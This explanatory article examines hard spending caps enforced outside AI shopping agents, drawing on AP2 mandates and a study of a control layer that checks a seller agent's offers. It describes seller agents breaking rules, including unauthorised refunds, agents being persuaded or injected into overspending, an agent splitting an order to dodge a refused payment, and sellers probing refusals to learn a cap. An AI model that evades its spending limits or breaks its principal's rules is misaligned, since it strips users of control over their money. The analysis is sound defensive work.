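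## Spending limits enforced outside the agent

A hard cap applies at a later stage than the fixes inside the agent. Ordinary software compares the bill with the limit before any money moves. If the limit is $100 and the bill is $105, the software blocks the payment, whether the agent added the prices incorrectly or a seller persuaded it to buy an extra item.

### The case for ignoring the cause

The software would block the payment in almost every failure in the office example. It needs only the amount due and the limit, so nobody has to reread the conversation or interpret the agent's reasoning.

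A cap also keeps working when sellers change their methods. With practice, a seller might find a way around a buyer agent's training, but practice won't help it get past a check that only compares the price with the cap.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses similar reasoning. It assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. An agent under a seller's influence may still make a poor choice, but the documentation argues that checks at payment keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded".

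This argument is strong for budget violations, because a cap that counts every payment and fee makes them impossible. It is less convincing as a complete answer to overspending, because blocking a purchase also has drawbacks and a seller can take a lot of money without reaching the limit.

### Checking a seller's offers before they take effect

A June 2026 experiment measured the benefits and drawbacks of outside checks, though on a seller agent rather than a shopping agent. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) placed software between the seller and the marketplace to examine each offer before it took effect. The seller faced 50 simulated hostile buyers under each of six arrangements. A deal counted as valid if the seller broke no rule.

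| Control on the seller | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Reminders of the rules in its prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on its minimum price | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Blocking of all forbidden actions | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| Full system, without replacement offers | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| Full system, with replacement offers | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

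Reminders didn't help, but the four-point difference between the first two rows is only two negotiations, too few to show that the reminders made things worse. The seller broke the rules almost every time even though it had been given them, which is a good reason not to rely on a budget written into a prompt.

Violations still occurred in 42% of negotiations with the price check in place. Shi and colleagues don't explain what these were. The seller was probably breaking rules unrelated to its minimum price, since the study also counts actions such as unauthorised refunds as violations.

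Blocking every forbidden action removed the violations, but more than a third of the negotiations then ended without a deal. In the benchmark, the seller could accept as little as $90 and the buyer could pay up to $120, so every failed negotiation could have ended in a sale. Blocking would look better in a test where many negotiations had no price acceptable to both sides.

A second comparison suggests why blocking loses sales. ToolGuard, a system that turns written policies into code, refused forbidden proposals and gave the seller one more try. It refused 71 of 74 proposals, and 34 of the 37 retries failed to produce a permitted offer. Only 60% of those negotiations ended in a valid deal. Allowing more retries might have helped, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that ToolGuard is worse in general.

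Their own system did better because it replaced a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one. If a seller with a $90 minimum offered $85, the software changed the offer to $90 and the negotiation continued. This raised the share of valid deals to 94%.

The replacement is also the worst price the seller can accept. The seller's reward is its profit above the minimum, less a small penalty for each round. In a separate run with GPT-5.4 as the seller, the average reward fell from 26.95 without the system to 18.39 with it. It also fell with Gemini 3.1 but rose with Qwen 3.5. Shi and colleagues argue that rule-breaking had inflated the earlier rewards. They may be right, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the fall came from selling at the minimum.

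The study controlled only sellers, so any conclusion about buyers is an inference. Blocking should work just as easily for buyers, since software can compare an offer with a maximum instead of a minimum. Replacement is more awkward, because it could lead a buyer to spend its whole budget. If the cologne buyer had offered $60, software could have lowered the offer to the buyer's $56 limit, and a sale at that price would have left none of the budget unspent.

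To get a $105 shopping basket under $100, the software would have to remove an item, because there is no offer to lower. It can't tell from the total that the office needs the lamps more than the bulbs, so it has to return that decision to the agent or the principal.

### How a signed limit reaches the payment

A hard cap must be one the agent can't alter. In AP2, the shopping agent first drafts two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers the money. Both begin as "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

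The user then sees the conditions on a separate screen, which must run on ordinary code, and approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. This produces a cryptographic signature that would no longer match if the agent later changed the limit. The open mandates also contain the agent's key, so nobody else can use them.

Once the agent has filled a basket, the merchant signs the finished checkout, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant checks the items, and the company that supplies the card or wallet checks the amount before it releases the means of payment. If a checker finds a condition that the purchase breaks, or one it doesn't recognise, it must refuse and return a signed receipt with an error code. In some cases the checker can instead ask the user to approve the purchase in person.

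The payment mandate can cap a single payment, cap the total of repeated payments and list permitted payees. The checkout mandate can list acceptable products and quantities. These conditions catch different problems, as four versions of the office's order show.

| Purchase | Maximum of $100 per payment | Total budget of $100 | Only three lamps and two strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbs added, $105 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
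| Planned basket, $93, the day after a $12 order under the same payment mandate | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| $5 warranty added after a sales pitch, $98 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Same goods from a more expensive shop, $99 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The product list is the only condition that catches the cheap warranty. But the user has to approve products in advance, so the list suits repeat orders better than searches for something new.

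The agent drafts the spending limit, so a competence error can make the limit itself wrong. If the agent writes $1,000 instead of $100 and the user approves it without reading carefully, every later check will enforce the wrong number. A budget of "around $100" is harder to handle because the software needs an exact maximum and the user never gave one. The agent has to choose a figure, and the user has to notice if it is too high.

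Programmers can also get the units wrong. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, yet its short example gives 100.50. It doesn't specify whether the total budget is in dollars or cents. If one program writes a $100 budget as 10000 and another reads that number as dollars, the cap becomes $10,000.

Visa is building payment systems for agents that include spending limits and approval controls, according to *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL. In Australia, an agent has used Mastercard's Agent Pay to buy cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. Mastercard said that the cardholder had consented and that the bank and the cinema had both received updates on the transaction, according to Information Age's *AI shopping arrives in Australia, retailers revolt*. Consent limits spending only if the cardholder sets a maximum amount and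 software enforces it.

### What passes under the cap

A spending cap doesn't prevent overpayment below the cap, and a generous one may encourage it, since AI buyers with bigger budgets have tended to bargain less. A seller that learns the cap can also raise its price to match. The office's basket should cost $93, but a seller that knows the $100 limit can charge $100 and pass every check on the amount.

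AP2 makes it somewhat harder for a merchant to learn the cap. The cap is in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment companies, while the merchant receives the checkout mandate. A merchant may act as its own payment processor and would then see the cap, but only after signing the checkout, so the information would mostly help with later sales. The agent may also reveal the cap in conversation, as many buyers did in the consumer-market experiments.

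Refused payments can also reveal the limit. Suppose a seller quotes $140 for the office's basket and the payment fails. The seller tries $120, which also fails, then $100, which goes through. The seller now knows roughly what the cap is. Locking out sellers after two failed payments would make this harder, but it would also lock out honest sellers whose first prices were too high. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own system, which they didn't test. An opponent that worked out the price at which the software replaces offers could hold out for exactly that price.

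Setting the cap close to the expected price reduces the possible loss but blocks more purchases. With a cap of $94, the office could overpay by only $1 on its planned basket, but a $2 rise in the delivery charge would stop the order.

The agent can also buy the wrong thing at an acceptable price, as agents often did in Visa's test with televisions and laptops. Or it can pay the wrong seller. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI tools have accidentally directed shoppers to shops that scammers created. If the office's agent pays $93 to a fake shop, the office loses all of it, even though the payment is $7 under the cap. A list of permitted payees would prevent that payment but would also stop the agent from buying at an unfamiliar shop with better prices.

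Several small purchases can add up to more than the principal wanted to spend. The total budget in AP2 counts only payments under the same mandate. An office that signs one mandate for $100 of lamps and another for $100 of stationery has authorised $200, even if it had only $150 to spend. Spending through a card or account outside the protocol doesn't count toward the budget either.

An agent might also respond to a refusal by splitting the $105 basket into two orders that each cost less than $100. If the mandate was for a single purchase, the agent isn't supposed to use it again after the first order succeeds. Under AP2, the ordinary-code part of the shopping agent should enforce this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases under one mandate, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

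Fees charged after checkout can also avoid the cap, because the software checks only the current payment. If the merchant includes the $8 handling charge in the signed checkout, the bill is $101 and the software refuses it. But a courier may collect import duty at the door, or a shop may deduct a return fee from a refund. The software never checks these charges, so the office can spend more than $100 even though the cap worked as designed.

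### Why blocked attempts need a log

A cap that blocks every overspend brings the recorded violation rate to zero, which removes the most obvious evidence of what the agent is doing wrong. If one agent never tried to overspend and another tried in 20 of 100 purchases, neither agent's payments would include a violation. The second agent's principal would still be missing 20 purchases, at least until someone stepped in.

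An agent that tries to exceed its spending limit would probably also waste money on some purchases within the limit, so blocked attempts are a warning about losses that the cap can't detect. A sales pitch that gets an agent to agree to $108 when its limit is $100 could also get it to agree to $98 for a $93 basket, and the cap would stop only the first purchase.

To show why an agent tried to overspend, the log needs to include the agent's own total, the seller's messages and a copy of the page the agent read, as well as the refusal. AP2 could return the same error code whether the agent made an addition error or gave in to a seller's plea.

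Suppose software blocks 20 purchases for exceeding the spending limit, and the log includes the agent's total for each. In 15 cases, the agent's total was below the limit, so the agent had the wrong figure. Having it re-read the bill at checkout is a sensible first fix. In the other five, its total was above the limit. The agent may have given in to a seller or compared the two numbers wrongly, as the cologne buyer did. Rerunning those five without the sales talk would help show which happened.

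Shi and colleagues built this kind of record into their system. It stores what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, any change the software made and the action that took effect. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, negotiations averaged 13.58 logged events with the system and 7.36 without it. They use the number of events to measure transparency but don't analyze the events to find out why the seller broke its rules, so the study doesn't show how often the cause was a mistake and how often it was pressure.

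Detailed logs reduce users' privacy. The Star's *Agentic commerce* (2026), an article from the German news agency dpa, notes that shopping agents already need extensive information about a user's preferences and past purchases, which is difficult to reconcile with the EU's rule that companies should collect as little personal data as possible. Keeping every conversation adds to the data collected. A company could store less by saving full conversations only for blocked purchases, but it would then have no full conversations from allowed purchases to compare them with.

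### Who bears the loss

It is often unclear who has to pay for a loss that the cap fails to prevent. Roberts describes liability for agents' rogue purchases as unresolved, and the available answers depend on whether the user authorised the purchase.

US consumers can challenge unauthorised credit card charges and certain billing errors. Their protection is less clear when they gave an agent permission to buy and it misunderstood the request. According to KSL, several large banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, say that the user may have to pay in that case. The banks have an interest in saying so, since they might otherwise have to cover some of the refunds. But *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of banks has also warned that AI shopping could develop faster than consumer protections and industry standards.

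A signed limit may make some of these disputes easier for the user and others harder. If a $105 payment goes through despite a $100 limit, a company that should have checked the amount failed to. If the payment is $98, the user appears to have authorized it by signing the limit, even if the agent misread a price or a seller persuaded the agent to add a warranty.

PayPal says in a developer post about AP2 that accountability rests with real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not with the agent. So nobody can end a dispute by blaming the software, but this doesn't settle which party pays. The examples also leave out the company that built the agent. For some US cardholders, American Express's cover for registered agents avoids the question of who pays.

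The user has a better claim if the seller gave false information. According to *I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the consumer group Which?, retailers in the UK must give consumers the information they need to make an informed purchase, and the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March that this also applies to the AI agents retailers use. The rule is much less useful against a seller that persuades the agent honestly. *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, from the law firm Bristows, discusses whether existing rules are still enough, including when an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of its user's interests. It notes that the regulator has published research on these questions.

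Until the rules are clearer, users have to protect themselves. The German computer magazine *c't*, whose advice appears in The Star, advises them to set spending limits, never give an agent full access to a bank account and always confirm purchases manually. Manual confirmation can catch a wrong product, an unfamiliar seller or an unwanted warranty that a spending limit might not stop. But it removes much of the convenience of using an agent, and it works only if the user reads the basket before approving it.
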